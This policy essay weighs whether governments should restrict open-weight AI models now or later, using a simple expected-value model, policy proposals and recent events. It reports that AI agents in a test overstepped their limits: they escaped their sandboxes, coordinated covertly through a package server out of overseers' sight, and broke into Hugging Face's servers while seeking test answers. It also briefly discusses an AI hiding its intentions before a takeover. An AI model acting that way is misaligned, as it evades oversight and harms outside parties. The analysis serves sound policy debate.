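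Encryption software is a much closer parallel to open-weight models. The National Research Council warned that a single copy taken abroad could be used to make unlimited others. The Bureau of Export Administration found controls easier to enforce on proprietary encryption than on open-source encryption.

But leading AI models are far harder to create than encryption software. A few programmers could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics, which is one reason the controls failed. Few companies can afford to train a competitive open model. An old encryption program could also stay useful for years, while users of open models soon want newer ones.

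Limits on future releases therefore resemble a cap on CFC production more than they resemble the encryption controls, because they would apply to a few large producers and let existing users keep what they have. The comparison is weaker for safety, because old air conditioners eventually broke down, while an already published dangerous model would remain available.

A government could probably reduce legitimate use of an open model even after it is published. The National Research Council noted that free encryption software was easy to find online in 1996, but that large companies preferred products backed by reputable vendors. Limits on hosting would probably reduce companies' use of open models for a similar reason. Such limits would do much less to stop a capable attacker, just as encryption controls did little to stop major powers from making their own encryption.

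Open models meet the other conditions unevenly:

- **Substitutes.** Most businesses could switch to closed models, so they are better placed than the owners of refrigerators were in 1988, though researchers who need to examine weights are not.
- **Compensation.** No government has offered to pay users of open models to switch. The cost need not be prohibitive. Nagle and Yue's highest estimate for 2025, $1.23 billion, is about a quarter of the approved costs for rural networks, although the figure would be higher today.
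- **Visible harm.** Attackers have used open models, including in the 2026 attacks on South Korean financial institutions, but nothing has yet had the effect on public opinion that the ozone hole did. If the first such event is a pandemic, it will come too late to prevent the worst harm.

Foreign supply is probably the biggest difference from the CFC case. The Montreal Protocol began with 23 signatories, but every country eventually ratified it, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, so a company that stopped making CFCs could expect its foreign rivals to face limits too. An American developer that stopped publishing weights in December 2026 would have no assurance that Moonshot or Z.ai would face similar limits.

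## Does waiting defeat its own purpose?

Waiting defeats its own purpose only if a government could pass a lasting restriction on open-weight models now but could not pass one later. The first condition is more doubtful than the second, because open models had effective defenders before many businesses relied on them. The bigger problem is that waiting depends on a warning clear enough to provoke a response and early enough for that response to help.

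### The argument in full

The objection to the "safe now, dangerous later" position has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Today's open models are safe enough to publish, so governments leave them alone.
2. Some later open models will be dangerous enough that limiting their publication is worth the cost.
3. In the meantime, businesses, researchers and governments come to depend on open models.
4. Their dependence makes a later restriction much less likely to pass in time.
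5. A government that tried to restrict open models early would have a reasonable chance of success, and the restriction would last.
6. Therefore, a government that waits gives up a restriction it could have had and probably won't get another chance.

Premises 1 and 2 restate the position, so anyone who holds it already accepts them. Premise 3 is partly true. Use of open models has grown enormously, but most businesses could probably switch to closed ones at a modest cost.

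Premise 4 is harder to judge. In November 2026, officials discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to Reuters in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), they wanted to discourage reliance on these models without imposing restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. This is fairly direct evidence that officials worry about how American companies would react. But fear of Beijing's reaction would have discouraged restrictions even if no American company had used a Chinese model.

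Premise 5 is the weakest. Even when few businesses depended on open weights, France, Germany and Italy resisted strict rules for large models in 2023, and Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Congress has also been slow to regulate AI of any kind. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If an early restriction was never achievable, the government lost nothing by waiting, though dependence may still make a later restriction harder.

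### When waiting costs something

| | **Restriction feasible later** | **Restriction not feasible later** |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasible now** | Waiting keeps the benefits of openness and the option to act | Waiting undermines itself |
| **Not feasible now** | Waiting is the only way to get a restriction | No restriction passes, whether or not the government waits |

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee made a version of this argument when they compared Chinese models with Huawei equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, years before Congress paid to remove their products.

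Congress did eventually act, though, so restricting Huawei was still feasible later, but it cost much more than acting early would have. That is a good reason to act sooner, but it does not show that waiting makes action impossible.

Whether a government can act early also depends on the restriction. Several governments banned DeepSeek from their own devices in early 2025 with little trouble, while a limit on publishing weights would probably have failed at the time. A government that could not have restricted publication may still regret how dependent its businesses have become. It could have tried to reduce that dependence in other ways, but not by limiting publication early.

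### A simple model

Feasibility is usually a matter of degree, so it helps to replace the yes-or-no answers in the table with probabilities. The model uses five quantities:

- **L** is the loss that a timely restriction would prevent.
- **B** is the benefit of openness until then.
- **q** is the chance of restricting later, if the government waits.
- **p** is the chance that an early attempt succeeds.
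- **F** is the political cost of a failed attempt.

The model assumes that an early restriction lasts and that a failed attempt leaves q unchanged. A government that waits gains B, but has a 1 − q chance of losing L, so its expected result is B − (1 − q)L. If it tries early and succeeds, it gives up B and avoids L, for a result of zero. If it tries and fails, it gets the same result as waiting, minus F. Trying early is therefore better when:

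p[(1 − q)L − B] > (1 − p)F

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. They set L at 100 and B at 30.

| q | p | F | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Any above 0 | 0 or more | Below 0 | 0 or more | Wait |
| 0.5 | Any above 0 | 0 | Above 0 | 0 | Try early |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 8 | 3 | Try early |

If dependence cuts q from 0.8 to 0.5 and a failed attempt does no harm, acting early becomes better than waiting. But waiting is better again if an early attempt has only a 10% chance of success and failure means a loss of 5. With that loss, an early attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%.

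The size of the fall in q matters less than where q ends up. When F is zero, the two choices are equally good at q = 0.7. Dependence that cut q from 0.95 to 0.75 would make a later restriction less likely, but waiting would still be better. A smaller fall, from 0.75 to 0.65, would make waiting the worse choice.

Both of the model's assumptions are doubtful. American controls on encryption exports lasted for decades and then largely collapsed as demand grew, so an early limit on open weights might not survive until it was needed. If r is the chance that it survives, and the government can't try again if it doesn't, the left side becomes p[(r − q)L − B]. With q at 0.5, an early restriction would need more than an 80% chance of surviving to be worth attempting, even if failure did no other harm.

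A failed attempt can also change q. California enacted a weaker law, SB 53, a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047, so the first bill may have helped build support for the second. If a failed attempt raises q by 0.05, the expected loss falls by 5, cancelling out the political harm in the third row of the table. If the failure discredits the idea and lowers q by 0.05, the total harm from failing doubles to 10.

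### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

The blogger Scott Alexander defended waiting in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He thinks open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run, but he also thinks a campaign to ban them now would use up all of the AI safety movement's political capital and goodwill "and still fail". In the model's terms, he thinks p is close to zero and F is large.

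Alexander also expects q to be high, because he thinks people hate preparing for disasters but love reacting to them, sometimes excessively. He cites the September 11 attacks, COVID and the Hugging Face incident. His rule is that activists should demand early action only when waiting for the "first foreshock", a smaller disaster before the big one, would be too late.

He thinks hacking fails this test, so activists should wait. He expects criminals to use open models to do billions of dollars in damage, and governments to then panic and ban the models. He makes a similar argument about biological weapons, noting that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times more effective, and he thinks an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to bring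 a ban.

Alexander makes an exception for a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He doubts that open weights add much to this danger, because closed models are about six months ahead and, if safe, could help people prepare. Raschka more recently measured the lead at about three months, which would halve the time to prepare.

The opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, makes the same prediction but draws a different conclusion. It warns that one misuse "could end openness altogether", so it calls for clear release standards before that happens. People who value open models have good reason to agree, because a ban written in a panic would probably cover many harmless models and so could do more harm than a careful restriction passed earlier.

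### What was the Hugging Face incident?

The Hugging Face incident, which Alexander cites as support, began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards in sandboxes, isolated computers that were not supposed to have internet access. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on the hardest tasks got onto the internet through Artifactory, a program that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. They also used Artifactory as a message board to share discoveries and divide up work. On July 10, one agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed online. The next day, agents looking for the test's answers used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

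Most of the agents already had the answers. They had read that the test would also check how they found the answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the public models on the site.

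An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, with some help from the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. No open-weight model was involved. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expected many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

### Did it change policy?

By early December, the incident had not led to any binding federal limit on AI models, open or closed. Much of what the government did afterwards was already under way. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the change in Washington's attitude to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented cyber capabilities. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary review of the most capable models and, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, explicitly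 created no mandatory licensing for new model releases.

On July 17, four days before OpenAI admitted its role, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Bloomberg reported the same day that officials were considering an independent regulator.

Members of Congress introduced bills within days of OpenAI's announcement. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists a testing bill from Senator Mark Warner on July 21 and the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran two days later. Warner introduced his bill on the day of the announcement, so he had almost certainly drafted it beforehand. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, which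 they cannot do with copies of published weights.

The clearest direct effect was a proposed amendment. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted new rules on containing models because of the incident. In September, 20 organisations cited the summer's incidents when they asked the Senate for binding safety standards, but their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) does not mention open weights.

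The White House kept relying on voluntary measures. It finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed a safety accord. The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, but they face no penalty for missing that date, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). The six did not include Amazon, which publishes the best American open models, or Moonshot, which publishes the best Chinese ones. In August, the Japanese trade publication Cloud Watch had already called it strange that the American safety review excluded open-weight models (*Open Weights Are Outside the Review*, 2026).

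The incident also gave supporters of open models a new argument, because Hugging Face had used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack after closed models refused to help. Nvidia cited this when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft, Hugging Face and others on July 27. David Sacks, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that American models should not have limits that Chinese models did not have.

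The incident is therefore weak support for Alexander's theory. It doesn't refute the theory either, because the damage was small and open models did not cause it. A deadly attack using an open model might well produce a very different reaction.

The announcement of Mythos seems to have affected policy more than the break-in did, even though it demonstrated an ability and was not a disaster. That is encouraging for supporters of waiting, because closed models usually demonstrate a dangerous ability months before open ones have it. But officials responded to Mythos mainly with measures for closed models, so it is unclear whether a demonstration would be enough to make them limit open weights.

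### A first disaster may be too large or too late

Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that the first attack may already be catastrophic. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack between the point where AI doubles an attack's effectiveness and the point where AI multiplies it by 1,000.

By a rough calculation, the chance of a warning attack depends heavily on how quickly the increase from 2 times to 1,000 times happens. That increase takes about nine doublings, which would take three years at four months each, or nine months at one month each. If AI-assisted attacks happen at random, once a year on average, the chance that none happens is about 5% over three years and 47% over nine months. But Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. At four attacks a year, the chance of no warning in nine months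 falls to about 5%.

People would still have to recognise the warning. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the message board. They had Artifactory rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages. The tests resumed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within a week.

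Investigators may also struggle to show that an open model was responsible. Hugging Face could not tell whether its attacker had used a closed or an open model until OpenAI found the activity in its own systems. A criminal who runs downloaded weights on a private computer leaves no record with the developer. Companies that oppose a ban could then argue, perhaps correctly, that nobody had proved an open model was to blame.

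Finally, the ban has to take effect in time. The most important of the December bills would mostly take effect 18 months after passage, although its emergency powers would begin much sooner. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a smaller disaster comes first, a 90% chance that it leads to a ban, and a 60% chance that the ban takes effect before the catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a q of about 0.49. Each step looks fairly likely, but q is well below 0.7, the value at which waiting and trying early are equally good in the model when failure does no harm.

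A ban would also leave the attacker's model in circulation. This matters more for biology than for hacking because biological defences take longer to build, so Alexander's case is much stronger for hacking than for pandemics. He expects hacking alone to get people's attention, and a broad ban after a major hack would protect against both threats. But a government might instead limit only models with dangerous cyber skills, or give defenders better open tools, as Nvidia's alliance proposes.

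### Do users need models above the danger level?

Supporters of waiting can also argue that dependence won't cause much resistance, because most users don't need dangerous models. A shop that uses an open model to answer customers doesn't need one that can help design a virus. If a restriction covered only the most dangerous releases, the shop would have little reason to fight it.

By 2025, some developers had begun to keep their best models closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, explains that OpenAI approved its open model gpt-oss partly because it was behind the best closed models. Meta had delayed its largest open model and cited new safety concerns as a reason to withhold its most capable systems.

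The commentary argues that weaker open models are not good enough. If the best models are all closed, businesses and public agencies that need them will have to rent them from a few large companies, and won't be able to inspect or adapt them. The commentary accepts limits on technology designed for unlawful use, but would require strong evidence of serious risk before any limit on general-purpose models. In August 2025 it could still describe the advantage that the best models gave criminals as negligible, but that is no longer a safe description of the models' cyber abilities.

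How well the reply works depends on the danger. Few businesses would notice if open models could not help with dangerous biology. Cyber skills are much harder to separate from ordinary usefulness, because a model that is very good at writing and repairing software will probably also be good at finding security flaws. A limit on cyber ability could therefore deny programmers the models they most want.

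Users' needs also change. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index that Raschka used in December 2026. Suppose a government sets the danger level at 350. A company happy with Kimi would lose almost nothing at first. If closed models reached 450 two years later, while open ones had to stay below 350, the company would be far behind competitors that used closed models. It would then have to switch to a closed model or campaign for a higher limit. Resistance might be weak when the restriction passed and grow afterwards, which would reduce its chance of lasting.

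### Would foreign models make a restriction pointless?

If Chinese developers would publish equally dangerous weights anyway, an American restriction would prevent much less harm, which lowers L in the model. For example, if foreign models would cause 80% of the harm regardless of American policy, L would be 20, which is less than the benefit of openness. Waiting would then be the better choice even if the chance of a later restriction were zero.

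This is probably the strongest reply to anyone who wants the United States to limit its own developers now. But it does not help someone who plans to restrict American models later, because the later restriction will be just as ineffective unless foreign supply changes in the meantime.

The United States has some influence over that supply. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Computing power is an obvious candidate, since the November rule may already delay the next models from Z.ai and Moonshot.

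An agreement with China would raise L again. Dependence would then matter more, because businesses in either country could try to block the agreement. Foreign supply is a good reason to think that dependence is not the main obstacle today, but dependence could become the main obstacle just when a restriction would be most useful.

### Does wide use build defences?

The last reply is that open models help defenders, so a society that uses them widely will be safer when dangerous models arrive. Hugging Face's investigation is the best example. Its agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in those records outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready before an attack.

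Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of the tool it needed to defend itself. He wants officials to test whether American models are useful to defenders before assuming those models can replace Chinese ones.

That is a strong argument against a sudden ban on use, but a weaker one against a limit on future releases, which would not affect existing copies. After the incident, OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted security teams. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

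Better defences would reduce L. If dependence has cut q to 0.5 and failure adds no further loss, defences would have to prevent more than 40% of the harm to make waiting the better choice again. At 40%, L falls to 60, and the expected loss from waiting is 30, the same as the benefit of openness. Preventing more than that might be achievable for hacking, because defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and fix flaws first.

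It seems much less likely for biology. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop some attackers from obtaining what they need. But DNA suppliers can screen orders no matter how many businesses use open models, so this protection is not a benefit of waiting.

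## What could keep later restriction possible while open release continues?

Governments could keep later restriction possible by deciding now which releases they will stop, letting people keep the models they already use, and helping to supply safer alternatives. These policies would make a restriction less burdensome for most legitimate users. But they only help if the rules are still in force when a developer has a dangerous model and a strong reason to publish it, and advance commitments in AI have a mixed record.

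### Release rules set in advance

Announcing a limit early mainly reduces resistance from people whom a ban would otherwise surprise. A business that knows where the limit is can avoid products that need models above it. A developer can decide how to sell a model before spending $200 million on training it.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed rules of this kind in *Beyond the Binary*. Evaluators would test advanced models against specific threats, and the results would determine how widely a developer could share each one:

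- Anyone could download a model that met the safety standard, as most models probably would.
- Only credentialed researchers could download a model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value.
- Other researchers could experiment with a risky model in a sandbox, without receiving its weights.

The think tank accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

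Testing would add proportionally more to small developers' costs. A $2 million set of tests would add 1% to the cost of a $200 million training run but 20% to the cost of a $10 million one. Exempting less capable models, as Amodei suggests, would avoid most of this problem.

The rules could fail if experts disagree about the threshold. *Beyond the Binary* compares reports on biological risk from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. But the Academies focused on specialised design tools and were fairly calm, while RAND focused on general-purpose models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. An official could cite one report as a reason to wait and the other as a reason to act. A law that specified the test and the threshold score would leave less room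 for such disagreement.

China's draft export rules show how much the choice of measure matters. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), the state broadcaster's affiliated account that announced the first registrations, lists some of the thresholds in *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the world's top ten. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the government also plans to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. Restricting models only while they are ahead of others makes sense if the aim is to protect a national lead, but it would be a poor safety rule. If twelve models could help somebody make a pathogen, a top-ten test would miss two of them, and others would drop out as newer models overtook them.

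The Chinese procedure has at least been quick, with DeepSeek and MiniMax completing their registrations within six days of the announcement. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the state-linked account as saying that AI companies can carry on commercialising "as usual". But MOFCOM mainly asks companies who is exporting what, to whom, for what purpose and at what price. Officials would not learn from the answers whether a model had crossed a danger level.

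An American version would also need to withstand a free-speech challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, although it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly and justify any ban in court, and a judge had to be able to rule promptly. A regulator bound by the same rules would need its evidence ready before a release, so it would have to choose its tests well in advance.

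### Letting people keep existing models

A government can avoid opposition from current users by restricting only new releases. *Beyond the Binary* does not propose withdrawing existing models, and suggests that a credible standard might still rate many of them as low-risk. China's draft also leaves out technology that is already public. A hospital could keep running its own version of Qwen, and the government would not have to pay to replace it, as Congress paid to replace Huawei equipment.

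Exempting existing weights leaves any danger in them in place. An exemption that began in January 2027 would cover GLM-5.3, which researchers have already used to turn security fixes into working attacks. But a ban on using GLM-5.3 would not remove it from criminals' computers, so the exemption reduces safety less than it might seem to.

Developers might also rush to publish before the deadline. A company that releases a flagship model every six months could publish two more during a year's notice. The government could avoid this by giving developers very short notice and users much longer. China required registration from the day of its announcement, including for exports already under way.

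It is harder to write an exemption that handles modified models. Suppose an exempt model scores 40 on a danger test with a limit of 50, and another company trains it further and raises its score to 55. If the exemption covers every modified version, developers can get around the rule by improving old models. If it covers none, the hospital loses its exemption even if its adaptation is harmless. The government could exempt modified versions unless they cross the limit, but testing all of them would be impractical. At $1,000 each, testing the 200,000 models derived from Qwen would cost $200 million.

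Evaluators could reduce the problem by testing the original model in its most dangerous form. Özcan and colleagues report that OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, fine-tuning the model to perform malicious tasks before deciding whether to release it. People soon published hundreds of versions without its safeguards, as OpenAI could have expected. If a model passes only with its safeguards intact, evaluators should assume that versions that would fail will appear soon after release.

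### Paying for safer substitutes

Public funding could pay for good open models that stay below the danger level. This would reduce resistance to later restrictions among users who need control over their software and would not accept a closed model. The Open Source Initiative points out that a business with its own weights can keep using one version, inspect how it behaves and run it without an internet connection. A closed service wouldn't allow the business to do these things, even if it were cheaper.

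The ATOM Project's proposed laboratories give some idea of the cost. Each would need a minimum of roughly 10,000 advanced chips. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that many would cost about $175 million a year. Three laboratories would need about $525 million a year before paying any staff, which is less than half of Nagle and Yue's highest estimate of what the market would have lost without open models in 2025.

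A public laboratory could also give researchers parts of an AI system that most commercial developers do not release. James Landay, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough*, says that open weights let researchers run a model but not fully examine it and build on it. For that, they also need other parts of the system. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) similarly treats weights as only one of seven components, alongside others such as training data, source code and operating records. A government could therefore publish more about a weaker model while restricting the weights of a stronger one.

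The main weakness of this policy is that customers may not want the substitutes. Brookings expects people around the world to choose the best models, wherever they are made, unless trade barriers stop them. A publicly funded model that must stay below a fixed capability level will fall further behind Chinese models each year if their developers face no such limit.

Funding would also create a new constituency, as Pierson's work on policy feedback predicts. The laboratories might campaign to raise the limit so they could publish better models, but they would have less reason than most developers to oppose having a limit, since it would stop competitors from publishing anything stronger. Congress could discourage such opposition by making the money conditional on passing the danger tests.

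### Access for verified users

Some researchers and defenders need capable weights even when the public should not have them. If they could get those weights through verified access, they would have less reason to oppose a restriction. *Beyond the Binary* takes its examples from medicine. The UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American database of genetic and health information, both check researchers before sharing sensitive data.

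Developers or governments would have to pay for the checks, secure computers and continuing supervision. Students, hobbyists and researchers at small foreign universities would probably find it hardest to qualify. They might still object to the restriction, though they would lose some of their best-known allies.

One leak could defeat a policy of restricting a model to approved users. If each of 1,000 approved users has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. With 50 users, it is about 5%. A government that approves more people to reduce opposition therefore makes the restriction less secure.

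Sandboxes avoid most of this risk because the weights stay with the developer. They are enough for testing how a model responds, but not for most interpretability research, unless the developer builds special tools at extra cost. Encryption might eventually let only approved users modify a model. *Beyond the Binary* mentions one such method, Deep-Lock, but describes it and similar safeguards as early-stage.

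### Controls on hosts and computing power

Governments could enforce a restriction on open-weight models through the companies that host them, even though people can copy the files. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that an American ban could reach the platforms and cloud companies that most users rely on for large models. Dangerous models would still circulate privately, but ordinary companies would have little interest in them, as with other goods on the dark web.

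These controls do little to reduce users' losses. They may also add powerful opponents, since Microsoft, Amazon and several specialist hosts signed the July letter against restrictions. A narrow rule would provoke fewer of these companies. For instance, the government could require hosts to record which large models they run, and order them to remove a model only after it fails a test. Hosts could still sell access to every other model.

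A criminal could get around American orders to hosting companies by renting computers in a country that ignores those orders, or by running a smaller model on a privately owned machine. The chips that developers need for their next models may be a better chokepoint, to use Khawam's term.

The Commerce Department is trying to use that chokepoint through a rule that took effect on November 19, three days after the department filed it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use controlled chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned businesses.

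Just Security says export controls can gain time but are unlikely to contain a technology that developers across the world share and adapt. That seems right for existing models. Delaying the next one by a few months could still be valuable if officials used the time to finish tests or negotiate with Beijing. However, chip controls limit harmless models as well as dangerous ones, so they are a crude way to enforce a rule aimed only at dangerous models.

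### Do advance commitments survive when they become expensive?

AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they will test models and what they will do if the models become dangerous. These frameworks are mostly voluntary, so they are a useful test of whether developers keep promises without being forced to.

Some companies kept their safety promises in 2025. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July for more safety tests and released it after finding it no more dangerous than existing models. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May, as its policy required, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Neither promise was very hard to keep, since both companies could still release their models.

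The frameworks did not bind competitors. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own framework, though the framework had never committed Meta to publishing one.

Companies have also loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety pledge and said it would race its rivals rather than delay a risky model, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. The companies loosened their commitments most where keeping them might have meant falling behind, which is also when a limit on open release would matter most.

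Promises to be open have not lasted much better. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. A year later, as Nobel and colleagues note, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Competition explains much of this, and some executives now want governments to set binding rules for all frontier developers. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) recounts that on September 12 Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and asked governments to require the same of every other frontier developer. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Gold, a software entrepreneur, instead proposed a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. He thinks this would slow AI development. It would also prevent developers from selling a dangerous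 model only through supervised servers, so they would have to publish it or keep it private.

A law should last longer than a voluntary promise, but governments also reverse their policies. The Trump administration abandoned the 2025 export rule on closed weights before most companies had to comply. *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that in December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee. Less than a year later, the administration tightened access to computing power abroad.

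An advance rule therefore has to survive until it is needed, and officials must then be willing to apply it. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, the restriction works 64% of the time. In the earlier model, waiting became as good as acting early at 70%, assuming a failed attempt did no harm. To reach 70%, both chances would have to be about 84%.

The best way to keep later restriction possible is probably to make it the default when politicians do nothing. If Congress had already required models to pass a test before publication, supporters of open release would have to get the law repealed. The tendency of American institutions to favour the status quo, which Pierson describes, would then help keep the requirement in place. Penalties and independent evaluators would also help, because a developer could not excuse itself by pointing to a competitor.

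None of the company examples tests a law of this kind. They give governments more reason to avoid relying on voluntary promises than to conclude that advance rules always fail.

### The Manhattan Institute's alternative

Some people would rather guarantee a supply of open models than prepare to restrict it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes "a safe harbor for open weights" that would protect AI laboratories from antitrust law. It would not give users a legal right to keep their models.

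The leading laboratories want to cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without competition authorities accusing them of collusion. The institute would offer that protection only to laboratories that publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those versions have passed independent risk evaluations.

The case for this trade is quite strong. American companies now publish open models irregularly, so a business that wants to plan ahead has a reason to choose Qwen or DeepSeek. Regular American releases would give it an alternative, and hosts would compete on price. If businesses moved to American models, the US government would have more control over the next version of those models than it has over Moonshot's next model.

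The schedule would also deliberately create dependence. Businesses would build products around the next release, and laboratories could argue that the government had accepted their side of a bargain. Both would make it harder to end open release completely. But limiting dangerous models might become easier, because the evaluations would already exist and everyone would have known that a model could fail them.

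A laboratory should lose its antitrust protection if its model passes the evaluations but it refuses to publish the model. A failed evaluation would stop the release of that model, but the laboratory would not have broken its promise. If all of its later models failed too, it might keep the protection while publishing nothing. A law based on this trade could prevent that by requiring the laboratory to offer a weaker model that passed.

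The trade also depends on the government's willingness to grant the exemption. The companies asked for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in AI development, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Without the exemption, the institute would need another way to persuade laboratories to publish.

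An opinion article in the Washington Examiner goes further in protecting open release. It argues that Americans should not need federal permission to publish weights, and that developers should not be liable indefinitely for what strangers build with them. Under its proposal, the government could still require reports of serious security incidents. Those reports would help officials understand an attack, but officials could not block the release of a dangerous model that had failed a test.

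### What happens when a model crosses the line?

Suppose the United States adopts a rule in January 2027. Evaluators remove a new model's safeguards and give it 100 realistic hacking exercises. If it completes 50 or more, the developer may sell access through its own servers but may not publish the weights. Verified defenders can apply for fuller access, and existing weights are exempt. A year later, an American company finishes a model that completes 60 exercises, up from 40 for its previous open model.

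The company can keep the new model closed or publish a version that is worse at hacking. Under the imagined rule, the weaker version would have to score below 50 even after evaluators tried to restore its hacking skills. Moonshot tried something like the second option in October 2026, when it launched an upgraded Kimi with a deliberately limited ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights of what was apparently the same model were released in early November.

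Now suppose there is no rule. The company publishes the full model in January 2028, and three weeks later criminals use it to attack several hospitals. Officials do not know which other open models could be used the same way, so they immediately forbid American companies to host or use any open model published in the previous year.

| Who is affected | What they lose under the advance rule | What they lose under the sudden ban |
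|---|---|---|
| Developer | Open release of its strongest version | Customers for every recent open model |
| Startup using a hosted model | Some later improvements | Its current model, overnight |
| Hospital running its own recent model | Some later improvements | A working system, perhaps with no lawful substitute |
| Hosting company | The chance to offer the new model | Many of its most popular models |
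| Security team | Time spent applying for access | Its tools, unless officials exempt it |
| Researcher who studies weights | The new weights, unless approved | All recent weights |
| Criminal | Easy access to the new model | Very little, since downloaded copies still work |

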